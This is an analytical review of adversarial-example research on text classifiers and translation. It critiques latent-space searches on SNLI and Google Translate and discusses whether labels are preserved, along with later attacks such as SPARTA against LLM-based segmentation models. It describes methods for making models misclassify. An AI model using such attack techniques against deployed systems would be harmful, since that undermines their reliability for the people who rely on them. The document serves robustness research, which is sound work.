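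The paper gives no distances for these ten sentences, so they may be further from the originals than a typical adversary is. Even so, the neighbouring sentences fairly consistently keep the grammar and general topic better than the facts, such as where the dogs are or what the man is playing, and entailment depends on those facts.

### Probing functions for Google Translate

A translation system outputs a sentence rather than a label, so it isn't obvious what counts as a changed prediction. Zhao, Dua and Singh instead used a probing function, a yes-or-no test of the translation. The search decodes nearby English sentences and submits them for translation until a translation passes the test. They reused the generator and inverter from the entailment experiments and queried Google's English-to-German system as it was in October 2017.

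#### Introducing a chosen word

One probing function passes if the German translation contains *stehen* ("to stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search produced "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated as "Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank". In the other two examples, people sitting on a floor became people standing on a field, and women sitting in a restaurant became kids standing in a restaurant.

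These translations are correct. The German contains *stehen* because the English now contains *stand* or *standing*, so Google's system translated a change of meaning. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that such sentences reveal no weakness in the system, and suggest using them to learn languages instead. For example, a German speaker could compare the sentences to see how English expresses *stehen*.

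To find errors, the test would also have to examine the English sentence. A translation that contains *stehen* would be suspicious if nobody in the English sentence is standing.

#### Detecting dropped verbs

Another probing function does examine both the English sentence and its German translation. A sentence passes only if it contains two particular verbs and its translation contains only one of them. The paper prints four sentences that passed.

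| Generated English | Google's German | What the German means | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen | People who are sitting in a "living-room meal" | *Eating* has become part of a noun |
| A man walking down a street playing | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt | A man who plays along a street | *Walking* is missing |
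| A man is laughing walking down the ground | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden | A man is laughing on the ground | *Walking* is missing |
| She is cooking dressed for a wedding | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit | She is cooking for a wedding | *Dressed* is missing |

The translation test compares each English sentence with its own translation, so it can reveal an error without label preservation. "People sitting in a living room eating" came from a sentence about a dim restaurant, but the change of setting doesn't matter, since a correct translation of the new sentence has to include the eating. The entailment test compares the answers for two different hypotheses, so a changed answer is evidence of an error only if the correct label is the same for both.

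The strongest of the four examples is "She is cooking dressed for a wedding". The English is grammatical, but a reader of the German translation would think she was preparing the wedding meal. "Walking down the ground" isn't natural English, so a bad translation of it is weaker evidence about how the system handles ordinary text.

The German translation in the living-room example is wrong, but the paper's account of the error is slightly inaccurate. The paper's English version of the German omits the eating, but the German keeps it as a noun in *Wohnzimmeressen*, a compound of *Wohnzimmer* (living room) and *Essen* (meal, or eating). The system also left the word *dim* in English when translating the original sentence, so the search didn't start from a correct translation in this case.

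A probing function can also raise false alarms, because a good translation may express an English verb in another way. For example, Google correctly translated "laughing and walking" in one of the original sentences as "beim Lachen und Gehen", which turns both verbs into nouns. A test that accepted only verb forms would count this as two omissions. A person still has to read the sentences the function flags, but that is much less work than reading every translation.

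Zhao, Dua and Singh concluded that the system often drops English words that act as gerunds. But a search for failures can't show how often they happen. That would require the share of failures among all the two-verb sentences sent to Google. Their description may also be too narrow, since *dressed* isn't an *-ing* form. In all four sentences, one verb form follows the rest of the clause without a linking word such as *and* or *while*. Two of the original sentences had such a word, and Google translated both without losing a verb. Four examples can't settle the matter, but adding *while* to the failed sentences and translating them again would be an easy test.

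Entailment can also be tested this way, for example by using each decoded sentence as both premise and hypothesis. The correct answer is then always entailment, so any other prediction is an error, however far the search has moved from the original. This would catch only crude mistakes, but it wouldn't depend on any assumption about the correct label.

### The small-change assumption

The attacks on entailment classifiers, like gradient attacks on images, rely on the assumption that a small enough perturbation leaves the correct class unchanged. Readers can check the published examples to see whether the changes were small enough.

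"The person is walking a dog" and "The man is lost in a bed" each differ from the original hypothesis by two replaced words. The correct label stays the same for the first sentence but probably changes for the second, so the number of replaced words isn't enough to tell whether the label is preserved.

Distance in noise space might separate the two better, but the paper gives no distances for individual sentences and no threshold below which the label should stay the same. The average distances are tiny compared with the length of a typical noise vector. By that standard, nearly every text adversary is a small change, including one that changes a man walking his dog into a man winning a race.

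In a gradient attack such as the fast gradient sign method, the attacker chooses the size of the noise in advance, so finding no error at that size is evidence of robustness. The iterative search in noise space has no such limit, and the hybrid search's upper limit is not based on the distance at which labels start to change. When a classifier is robust, the search therefore continues until it reaches sentences with different correct answers. This makes the assumption that the correct label stays the same least reliable for the most robust classifiers.

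The problem also occurs with images. Zhao, Dua and Singh attacked a classifier that distinguishes photographs of churches from photographs of towers. Some of their adversaries changed its answer from "church" to "tower" by turning a tree into a tower. The altered picture contains a tower, so the new answer may well be right. Like the sentences, these images differ from the originals in content, so the argument that imperceptible noise can't change the right answer doesn't apply to them.

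*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), a paper on images, treats small noise as a valid way to keep an image's label but uses a different method for entirely new images. It trains a GAN to produce images of a requested class, then keeps the class fixed and varies the rest of the GAN's input to search for images that the target classifier gets wrong. The correct label is the requested class, rather than one inferred from closeness to an original image.

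A version for entailment would need a generator that could write a hypothesis with a requested relation to a given premise. It would have to be good at the task being tested, and each of its mistakes would look like a mistake by the classifier. Automatic paraphrase checks are another option, but a filter that allows only paraphrases would also reject "The man is crying in the woods", which exposed a real error.

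### Relabelling the sentences as test cases

One could also drop the assumption and have people label the generated sentences. Each premise and its new hypothesis would become an ordinary test case, close to a point where the classifier changes its prediction. Researchers often call a group of slightly edited and relabelled examples a contrast set. The sentence about the man in the bed would then be a case that the TreeLSTM gets right, and the sentence about the person walking a dog would be one that the LSTM gets wrong.

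Another dataset on Hugging Face has groups of pairs that work this way. One group keeps the hypothesis "They are playing at the park" and varies the premise. If the premise is only that a group of people walk down a street at night, the label is contradiction. Adding that they are playing changes the label to neutral, and adding that they are playing at the park changes it to entailment. A classifier has to respond correctly to each added phrase to get all three right.

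The same dataset shows why the new labels need checking. Its longer premises about the street are ungrammatical. It also labels "A man and woman are grilling in the rain" a contradiction of a premise about a couple at a grill. That premise doesn't rule out rain, so the label should be neutral under SNLI's instructions.

SNLI's validation procedure would be a reasonable model. Bowman and colleagues accepted a label if at least three of five annotators chose it, which happened for 98% of the pairs they validated. Annotators would probably agree less often on generated sentences, since some are as odd as "lost in a bed", but one could discard the sentences with no majority label.

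Labelling the adversaries would take a moderate amount of work. The 1,260 test sentences and three classifiers give 3,780 adversaries, so five labels each would take 18,900 judgements, about a twelfth of the roughly 228,000 that Bowman and colleagues collected for validation. Collecting these labels would mean giving up the aim of evaluating classifiers without labelled data, at least for the sentences that the search returns.

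Relabelling only the adversaries would still miss some of the classifier's mistakes, because the search skips any sentence whose correct label changes while the classifier's prediction stays the same. If the embedding classifier had predicted "neutral" for the sentence about the man in the bed, no annotator would have seen that mistake.

One could also find such mistakes by labelling a sample of the nearby sentences that didn't change the prediction, and by testing every classifier on the adversaries found for the others. The paper gives only one classifier's prediction for each of the six entailment adversaries. Testing all three classifiers on all six would give 18 predictions and show whether the two weaker ones also predict that a man in a bed isn't walking among trees.

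## Measured distances and human judgements

To measure how far an adversary usually lies from the original sentence, Zhao, Dua and Singh ran the hybrid shrinking search on 1,260 SNLI test sentences against all three entailment classifiers and recorded the latent distance $\Delta z$ of each adversary. They preferred this to counting edits in the text because they thought edit counts were a poor measure of how much the meaning had changed.

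| Classifier | Average Δz | Share of sentences where it needed the largest Δz | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |

Both distance measures rank the classifiers in the same order as accuracy does. Zhao, Dua and Singh concluded that more accurate classifiers require larger changes, and that the distances can therefore be used to evaluate a classifier's accuracy even on unlabelled data.

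Zhao, Dua and Singh reported that the shares in the table are significant at p < 0.0005 by a sign test, which counts how often one classifier needs a larger distance than another and ignores the size of the difference. The TreeLSTM's lead is easily significant by such a test, but the LSTM's lead over the embedding classifier is less certain. The LSTM needed the largest distance for about 227 sentences and the embedding classifier for about 189. If the two were equally likely to need the largest distance, a gap at least that wide would occur 6% or 7% of the time. A direct comparison of the two over all 1,260 sentences might be clearer, but they don't report one.

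For about a third of the sentences, the TreeLSTM did not require the largest distance. So the distance for a single sentence is a poor guide to which classifier is better, and any ranking has to be based on averages.

The pattern was the same for handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71%, and the distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the images. Zhao, Dua and Singh then trained 80 digit classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data, and found a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance. This is their broadest evidence, but it comes only from images. The correlation may also come partly from comparing good classifiers with deliberately weakened ones, since a network with very few neurons or very little training data is likely to be inaccurate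 and also to change its predictions after small changes to the input. Most users would probably want to compare two well-trained classifiers whose accuracies differ by a point or two, which is harder.

### Can distance stand in for accuracy?

For text, the inference rests on three classifiers. Even if distance and accuracy were unrelated, ranking the three by each measure would give the same order one time in six.

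The distances also don't convert into accuracies. The LSTM is 7.6 points more accurate than the embedding classifier, and its average distance is 0.02 larger. The TreeLSTM is 19.4 points more accurate than the LSTM, and its average distance is 0.12 larger. That is over twice as much distance per point, though rounding makes the 0.02 very approximate. If a new classifier had an average distance of 0.20, one could guess that its accuracy lies between the LSTM's and the TreeLSTM's, but not where. Even that guess would depend on labelled data, because measuring the accuracies in the table required labels.

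Accuracy and robustness are also different properties. Accuracy is how often a classifier gives the right answer, and robustness is how much an input can change, while the right answer stays the same, before the classifier gets it wrong. Better training tends to improve both, which is probably why they rise together in these experiments, but a classifier can score well on distance without being accurate. For example, a classifier that always answers "neutral" is right only about a third of the time on SNLI, but no search can find an input that changes its answer.

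Average distance should also stop rising with accuracy near the top of the accuracy range, because even a perfect classifier changes its prediction when the right answer changes. Nobody has measured where it stops for these sentences. If the search gave a perfect classifier an average distance of 0.20, it would wrongly rank the TreeLSTM above that classifier.

Zhao, Dua and Singh partly answer this. They acknowledged that some adversaries look as if they belong to a different class, but observed that the classifiers concerned had required much more substantial changes, and argued that the distances can therefore still be used to evaluate classifiers. The argument works for comparing a fragile classifier with a good one. If the fragile classifier's prediction changes long before the right answer does, and the good one's changes only when the right answer does, the good one rightly gets the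 larger distance. But if one of two good classifiers keeps its prediction even after the right answer has changed, the extra distance counts in its favour when it should count against it.

The averages may also include sentences that a classifier got wrong to begin with. The definition of a natural adversary allows this, and Zhao, Dua and Singh don't mention excluding such sentences. At the accuracies in the table, the embedding classifier would be wrong about roughly 480 of the 1,260 sentences and the TreeLSTM about 140. A long distance from one of these sentences means that the mistake persists over a wide region, so it shouldn't count as robustness.

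All the text distances come from one generator and one inverter, so they may depend on that particular pair. Using the same noise space for every classifier only partly solves this, because the generator distorts distances unevenly and different classifiers' predictions may flip in different directions. Training several generators and inverters from different random starting weights would help check whether the ranking holds, particularly the small gap between the embedding classifier and the LSTM.

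### How small the distances are

A typical Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions has a length close to 10, so the average text distances are 1% to 3% of that length. The digit experiments used 64 dimensions, where a typical length is 8, and their average distances were about 16% and 20% of it. Relative to the size of the noise vectors, the text classifiers changed their predictions after steps roughly a tenth as long as those in the digit experiments.

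Zhao, Dua and Singh don't discuss this difference, so any explanation is an inference. Perhaps the decoder switches to a different sentence after very small steps in code space. Shen and colleagues warned that this can happen when an autoencoder's training doesn't encourage similar sentences to have similar codes. Using Yelp reviews, they also checked whether several models placed the sentences most similar to a given one among its nearest neighbours in code space. The ARAE recovered fewer than 1% of these similar sentences.

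That test used codes rather than noise vectors, and a different dataset. Its result seems to conflict with the finding by Jake Zhao and colleagues that sentences a few edits apart have codes with high cosine similarity, but both can be true. The codes of two similar sentences could point in nearly the same direction while the codes of many unrelated sentences are even closer.

Jake Zhao and colleagues' interpolations provide stronger evidence against the decoder explanation. In one of them, the sentence stayed the same for the last four points on a line between two noise vectors. Two random noise vectors in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart, so four neighbouring points on a line of ten evenly spaced points span about 4.7, which is 18 times the TreeLSTM's average distance. At least one sentence in the original model therefore occupied a stretch of noise space far longer than the steps that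 changed these classifiers' predictions. This is only one example, and Zhao, Dua and Singh used a different encoder, but it is a reason to consider other explanations.

The inverter may be responsible, because the search returns a distance near zero whenever the prediction has already changed at the inverted point. Enough of these cases would lower the averages. For example, if half of the searches against the embedding classifier ended this way, the other half would have to average 0.24 to give the reported 0.12.

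The comparison with a length of 10 could also be misleading, because 10 is the typical length of the random vectors used to train the generator, and Zhao, Dua and Singh don't report the lengths of the inverted vectors. If the inverter returned vectors of length 2, a step of 0.26 would be 13% of the vector's length, much closer to the figures for digits.

One could tell these explanations apart without querying a classifier. Decoding the inverted points would show how many reproduce the original sentence, and measuring their lengths would show whether those are unusual. Decoding random points at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would show how quickly the words change. If the words usually change within a distance of 0.1, then $\Delta z$ reflects how many different sentences a classifier tolerates.

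### What readers thought of the sentences

Zhao, Dua and Singh also ran a pilot study with human readers. For each of 20 premise and hypothesis pairs, they generated one adversary against the LSTM and another against the TreeLSTM, and they received four responses to each question. The table shows the share of positive answers. The error margins are calculated here and assume that each share summarises 80 independent answers.

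| Question | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Is the adversary grammatical? | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Is it similar to the original? | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.58 ± 0.11 |

Each margin is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/80}$, where $p$ is the share. These margins are too narrow because four answers about the same sentence aren't independent. If one reader finds "lost at the woods" ungrammatical, the others probably will too. If all four readers always agreed, there would be only 20 independent observations and the margins would double, to between 0.15 and 0.22. The realistic margins are somewhere between the two. The margins also don't account for the choice of readers, and four other people might be stricter about what counts as similar.

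The 0.08 difference in grammaticality between the two classifiers' adversaries could be chance even if all 80 answers are independent. The difference in similarity is 0.23, with a margin of 0.14 if all 80 are independent and 0.28 if only 20 are. Readers probably found the TreeLSTM's adversaries less similar to the originals, but the study is too small to be sure. Comparing the adversaries in pairs that started from the same sentence would give a more precise answer, but that requires the individual responses.

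Zhao, Dua and Singh didn't report ratings of the original sentences, which makes the grammaticality scores harder to interpret. About one in nine SNLI hypotheses is a fragment. If readers marked fragments as ungrammatical, real hypotheses might not have scored much above 0.86.

The similarity scores give some support to $\Delta z$ as a measure of change, because the LSTM's adversaries had the shorter average distance and readers more often called them similar. The pilot study on digits, with 20 images and 13 responses per question, was a more direct test because readers chose which of two adversaries was closer to the original. They chose the random forest's over LeNet's 87% of the time, and also found LeNet's less like real handwriting (0.71 against 0.88).

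However, the same scores make it harder to interpret the TreeLSTM's flips as errors, because in about four in ten answers respondents said its adversaries were not similar to the originals. The method's evidence of error is therefore weakest for the classifiers people are most likely to use.

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) also collected ratings in *Manifold Preserving Adversarial Learning*, which compared the method with their own attack. Their readers rated 20 of the method's adversaries against the TreeLSTM and found 79.6% sound and 56.3% similar to the original, within two points of the pilot study's 0.78 and 0.58. The agreement is encouraging, particularly as Dia and colleagues had no incentive to favour a competing method. It may also be partly luck, because a sample of 20 sentences can have a margin of error of up to 22 points for similarity, and they don't give the number of readers.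 Their own attack scored about four points higher on both questions, a difference far too small to matter in samples of this size.

### The missing success rate

Neither set of readers judged whether the correct label had stayed the same. Similarity doesn't establish this, because a hypothesis can keep its correct label when its meaning changes, and changing one word can be enough to alter the label. So nobody knows what share of the method's flips preserve the correct label. Dia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the label holds up under a manual check, but they did not report how often this happened for text.

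Studies of other text attacks have measured how often adversaries keep their correct label, with very different results. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers labelled 200 adversaries from MNLI, a multi-genre entailment dataset, and chose the correct label 84% of the time. The figure for 200 news items was 77%. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), which tested sentences from financial news, an attack that used a fine-tuned paraphrasing model kept the correct label in 59% of cases, and the strongest competing attack did so in 50%. The same paraphrasing model without fine-tuning kept the label every time but fooled the classifier far less often.

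These rates can't be applied to natural adversaries. They come from attacks that replace words or paraphrase whole texts and are designed to preserve meaning, but the search in noise space has no such restriction. Natural adversaries could therefore have a lower rate, particularly against the TreeLSTM. The 2024 paper also warns that label preservation rates vary with the dataset, the instructions and how strict the raters are, and that the fairest comparison applies one procedure to every method.

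When Morris and colleagues tightened the automatic checks on synonym attacks to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Before any such tightening, the success rate for natural adversaries is close to 100%, because the iterative search continues until it finds a sentence that changes the prediction.

#### How to measure it

A study of label preservation would first remove sentences that the classifier got wrong and sentences whose prediction had already changed at the inverted point, then randomly sample the remaining adversaries. With 385 for each classifier, the margin of error would be at most about 5 points. The study should divide the sample evenly among hypotheses that began as entailment, neutral and contradiction, because a small edit breaks an entailment more easily than a contradiction.

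Annotators would follow SNLI's instructions and see each premise with its new hypothesis, but not the original hypothesis or the classifier's prediction, because either could influence their answer. Five annotators per pair would give 5,775 judgements for the three classifiers. This is practical, since *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, obtained labels from five crowd workers for each of 5,581 adversarial texts. The workers gave scores from 1 to 5, and a label counted as preserved if the median score was on the correct side of 3. An entailment study would instead take a majority vote among the three labels.

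The annotators should also label original pairs, mixed in at random, because otherwise ordinary disagreement would look like a change of label. On unaltered SNLI pairs, an individual annotator matched the majority only 89% of the time, so a match of 84% on adversaries would be a drop of only five percentage points. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses this kind of comparison, in which a drop in human accuracy from original to adversarial texts indicates that some adversaries no longer have their original label.

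The study should report both how often the correct label stayed the same and how often the classifier's new prediction was wrong, since a new prediction can be wrong even when the correct label has changed. The share of wrong predictions also needs a baseline, since the TreeLSTM misclassifies 11% of ordinary test pairs. A suitable baseline would be its error rate on randomly decoded sentences at the same distances, whether or not its prediction changed.

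Labelling those random sentences would also show how quickly correct labels change with distance. If 95% of sentences within a distance of 0.05 kept the original's correct label, for example, most changes in a classifier's prediction within that distance would probably be errors, and one could compare classifiers by how many sentences changed their predictions there. One would have to check the 95% figure separately for each starting label, and again for each new generator.

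## Later methods that search or certify a learned neighbourhood

Zhao, Dua and Singh combined a model that decodes points into sentences, a random search over those points, and an assumption that small steps keep the correct label the same. Later researchers replaced each part. Some built a different sentence model, some guided the search with gradients or rewards, and some checked whether the new sentence kept its label or meaning. A search that is better at flipping predictions is also better at finding sentences with a different correct label, so it needs a stricter check.

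### Gradients in place of random steps

*Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019), another version of *Manifold Preserving Adversarial Learning*, trains networks to choose the perturbation. One encoder turns a hypothesis into a code. Another encoder learns to give the same hypothesis a slightly different code, which a decoder turns into a new sentence. If the new sentence is too far from the original, training only pulls it closer. Once it is within a set limit, training also adjusts the networks to make the classifier's answer wrong. The gradient for this adjustment runs from the classifier's output back through the decoder to the encoder, so the attacker needs the classifier's weights. However, the attacker doesn't have to test thousands of random points for every sentence.

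Dia and colleagues also objected that Zhao, Dua and Singh confine the latent vectors to a Gaussian, which they thought captured meaning poorly. The objection applies less to the ARAE's codes, which have a learned prior. Dia and colleagues use encoders that don't assume a particular distribution, and they keep the altered codes plausible by moving them along directions computed from the codes of other real inputs.

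They tried three decoders for text: the ARAE's, a language model, and a convolutional network that expands a code into a sequence of words. The convolutional decoder gave the most legible sentences, but they published no measurements and noticed that it sometimes changed the meaning. Even with gradients, small changes to a code could leave the sentence unchanged, and large ones could turn it into nonsense. As the decoder got better at reproducing its input, it became harder to get a sentence that differed from the original but kept its meaning.

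An appendix lists nine generated hypotheses that passed a manual check of the label and nine that failed it, although the method had counted them as adversarial. All nine that passed started as contradictions, while six of the nine that failed started as entailments. In one that passed, the premise is about three dogs, and "There are four dogs" becomes "There are five dogs". The hypothesis is still false, so the classifier's switch to "neutral" is an error. In one that failed, the premise is "A skier", and "Someone is skiing" becomes "Man is skiing". Here "neutral" is correct, because a skier need not be a man. The lists are short, but they fit the expectation that a small edit breaks an entailment more easily than a contradiction.

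The manual check wasn't entirely consistent. The rejected examples include one with a premise about three youngsters shovelling snow, where the hypothesis changes from "Children working to clear snow" to "Kids working to clear snow". The label printed beside the new hypothesis is neutral. If that label was the classifier's prediction, the classifier seems to have made a real error on a near-perfect paraphrase.

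In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) built directly on Zhao, Dua and Singh's work but replaced the random search with one step of the fast gradient sign method, applied to a text's code. They attacked a classifier that sorts news reports into four topics. They counted a success only if the classifier had assigned the same topic to the original text and its unperturbed reconstruction. This test, which Zhao, Dua and Singh's pseudocode lacks, rules out cases where the autoencoder alone changed the prediction. With a step size of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 15% of world news reports and 33% of science and technology reports.

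But the reconstructions had little to do with the originals. A report about American cyclists winning Olympic medals became a story about a cricket match between India and Australia, and a report about sanctions on rebels in Burundi became one about Israeli troops killing two Palestinians in Gaza. Both kept their topic label, probably because the researchers trained the encoder to predict topics as well as to reconstruct text. Comparing predicted labels therefore can't detect this kind of failure. The attack then perturbs a different story from the original, so its success rate is poor evidence about small changes to the original reports.

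### Training a generator to write adversaries

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, moved the whole search into training. Their sentence model is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a Gaussian distribution for each text and pays a penalty if that distribution strays far from a standard Gaussian. One can therefore generate text by decoding a random Gaussian vector, without a GAN or an inverter. The decoder also receives a requested class, which in their experiments was a positive or a negative film review. Training minimises

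$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \sum_k \mathcal{L}^{k}_{\text{disc}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ contains the reconstruction loss and the Gaussian penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the target classifier assigns more probability to the wrong class, and $\phi$ sets its weight. The remaining terms come from discriminators, one for each class $k$, which learn to distinguish real reviews of that class from generated ones. The generator learns to produce reviews that the discriminators classify as real. The model feeds the classifier a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of a single word so that gradients can pass through the word choice.

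The discriminators check that a text matches its requested label, because a "negative" review full of praise should look unlike real negative reviews. Ren and colleagues measured the discriminators' effect by removing them. The table covers texts that the model generated from scratch after training on Rotten Tomatoes (RT) and IMDB film reviews. A text is valid if a human reader assigns it to the requested class and the classifier assigns it to the other.

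| | RT, with discriminators | RT, without | IMDB, with discriminators | IMDB, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 90.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Valid texts | 75% | 15% | 73% | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the classifier's prediction differed from the requested class slightly more often, but usually because the generated review had the opposite sentiment to the one requested. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make a classifier predict "negative" is to add words such as "bad". The validity figures come from samples of only 100 texts, but the drop in validity from 75% to 15% is far too large to be chance.

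This experiment shows most clearly that an attack can have a high flip rate even when most of its sentences have changed labels. The figures don't carry over to Zhao, Dua and Singh's search, which samples at random and doesn't learn to insert loaded words. But their search also has no counterpart to the discriminators. The ARAE's critic compares codes with those of real sentences in general, so a realistic sentence with the wrong label can still pass.

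Ren and colleagues' model can also alter an existing review. It changed the prediction for 87.1% of RT reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.1% and 90.5% for TextBugger, an attack that misspells words and swaps in synonyms. They didn't report how often human readers gave the altered reviews their original label. In one published example, the model turned a remark about having read a novel into one about loving it. The altered review still condemns the film, but much of it is no longer grammatical.

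Generating an adversary took 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for a gradient attack on word vectors. Training took about one hour for RT and three for IMDB. At those speeds, an hour of training saves time over TextBugger only after 100,000 texts. The trained generator doesn't query the target, but training requires the target's weights and must be repeated for each new target. The method also produces no counterpart to $\Delta z$ for comparing classifiers.

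The design suits sentiment because the label belongs to a single text. For entailment, the discriminators would have to judge pairs of sentences.

### Word substitution as a comparison

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, by Alzantot and colleagues, picked a random word to replace and found its eight nearest neighbours among word vectors that had been adjusted to place synonyms together. It then used a language model to keep the four that best fitted the surrounding words, and chose the one that most raised the probability of the wrong label. A genetic algorithm repeated these replacements for up to 20 rounds.

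The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and 70% of SNLI pairs, all of which the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. For SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues counted only changes between entailment and contradiction, and let the attack alter at most a quarter of the hypothesis. The average hypothesis has nine words, so that usually means two replacements. In one example, the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The classifier then predicted contradiction, which is wrong because the premise describes a runner striving for the finish line.

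Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the successful sentiment adversaries, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original label. This is a share of responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of examples that kept their label. Some reviews could therefore have lost their label for most readers while others kept it for everyone. The volunteers also rated how different the two versions were, averaging 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues ran no such study for entailment, so the 70% may include examples whose correct label changed, as may Zhao, Dua and Singh's results, although synonyms are less likely to change the correct label than a freely decoded sentence.

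The two groups also reached opposite conclusions about defence. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversaries to a sentiment classifier's training data, it learned to label those texts almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. Ren and colleagues' classifier went from 0% to over 90% accuracy on new adversaries after similar training, but these came from the same trained generator, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that generator. A learned neighbourhood makes it easy to produce training data, but robustness inside it may not extend to other rewordings.

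### SPARTA and the SONAR autoencoder

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) also searches around a sentence's latent vector, but it changes the sentence model, the search method and the check on meaning. It targets reasoning segmentation models, which take an image and an indirect question, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the object that answers it. The label is preserved if the new question is a valid paraphrase of the original, because the correct answer is then the same object.

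SPARTA uses SONAR, a pretrained multilingual sentence autoencoder with about a billion parameters, built from a translation system. Its encoder turns any question into a code, and its decoder turns codes back into text. SPARTA searches among these codes directly, so it needs neither a generator nor an inverter to find its starting point. It also avoids training a new autoencoder on short captions.

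SONAR's training does more than the ARAE's to make neighbouring codes similar in meaning. The decoder learns to translate a sentence from its code, and another loss pulls together the codes of a sentence and its translations. The model also learns to reconstruct sentences from clean or corrupted versions, which resembles the remedy Shen and colleagues proposed for disorganised code spaces. However, none of these terms specifically pushes apart the codes of sentences that differ only in a number or a negation.

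Zinkovich and colleagues tested SONAR on 790 questions from ReasonSeg, a reasoning segmentation dataset. Its reconstructions didn't always match the original wording. They scored 0.72 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in runs of up to four words on which an exact copy scores 1, while two other decoders scored 0.22 and 0.02. The codes of paraphrases formed clusters, which became less distinct for longer questions. One coordinate of the code also had a correlation of −0.956 with text length, so two paraphrases of different lengths can have less similar codes than their meanings would suggest.

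The search learns where to sample. It proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the question as $z_0$ and centre a Gaussian there, with a separate spread for each coordinate.
2. Draw 32 codes from the Gaussian and decode each one into a question.
3. Give each question to the segmentation model with the image, and compare the predicted area with the correct one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area that either covers.
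4. Shift the Gaussian's centre and adjust its spread to make low-IoU questions more likely, with a penalty on the centre's squared distance from $z_0$.
5. Decode the new centre, save the result as a candidate, and return to step 2.

Here $z_0$ is a code in SONAR's space, not a noise vector. Step 4 uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the distribution. Unlike Zhao, Dua and Singh's searches, SPARTA learns from every sample, including those that lower the IoU only slightly. It doesn't need the target's weights or gradients, but it needs the correct area for every image, so it can't test models without labelled data, which was one of Zhao, Dua and Singh's aims.

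The appendix lists 100 iterations of 32 samples, or 3,200 queries for each question, slightly more than the 1,200 to 2,600 estimated for the iterative search on an SNLI hypothesis. SPARTA therefore still needs many queries despite its better feedback, though it searches for a large drop in performance and not just the nearest change of label.

### The paraphrase filter

SPARTA's distance penalty discourages changes in meaning but can't rule them out, so a filter checks the saved candidates. Qwen3-32B, a large language model, scores each pair of questions from 1 to 5, and only a 5 passes. Text rules reject any candidate that changes the capitalisation or the final punctuation. A separate model turns both questions into vectors, whose cosine similarity must be at least 0.825. This threshold removes long, riddle-like rewordings that the language model tended to accept. One described the youngest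 person in a picture as the one closest to the start of a line arranged by birth.

Zinkovich and colleagues tested the filter on 310 pairs they labelled by hand. The best version found 85% of the valid paraphrases (recall 0.847), but about a third of the pairs it accepted were invalid (precision 0.671). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.749. With the language model alone, precision was 0.530.

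These figures come from a difficult sample, in which most pairs already had the language model's top score and 60 were unusually long, so precision could be better on SPARTA's ordinary output. But the researchers chose the similarity threshold using the same 310 pairs, which tends to make the result look better than it is. For each question, the last step of the evaluation picks the accepted candidate that causes the largest drop in IoU. A candidate that now describes a different object should cause a very large drop, so this step favours the mistakes that the filter fails to remove.

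Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that SPARTA doesn't guarantee valid paraphrases and that some of its output may seem unnatural to users. They attribute the unnaturalness to the limits of current text autoencoders, and suggest building the validity check into generation. That would avoid queries on invalid questions, but the search might then exploit the filter's errors. Testing for this would require new human labels.

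### Results on segmentation models

The experiments used 300 examples from each of two datasets and six versions of three segmentation models. At a threshold of 10%, for example, an attack succeeds if an accepted paraphrase lowers the IoU by at least a tenth of its original value. The table shows the average success rate over all thresholds, in percent, for SPARTA and for the best of three baselines. The first baseline uses a single ordinary paraphrase generated by Qwen3. The second, PAIR, uses Qwen3 to revise its paraphrase repeatedly based on the IoU. The third, GBDA, uses the target model's gradients to replace words.

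| Target model | LLMSeg-40k, best baseline | LLMSeg-40k, SPARTA | ReasonSeg, best baseline | ReasonSeg, SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 13.5 | 26.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| LISA-7B, explanatory | 16.1 | 24.6 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| LISA-13B | 11.0 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 16.3 |
| LISA-13B, explanatory | 11.4 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| LISA++ 7B | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| GSVA-13B | 16.0 | 27.9 | 15.1 | 22.7 |

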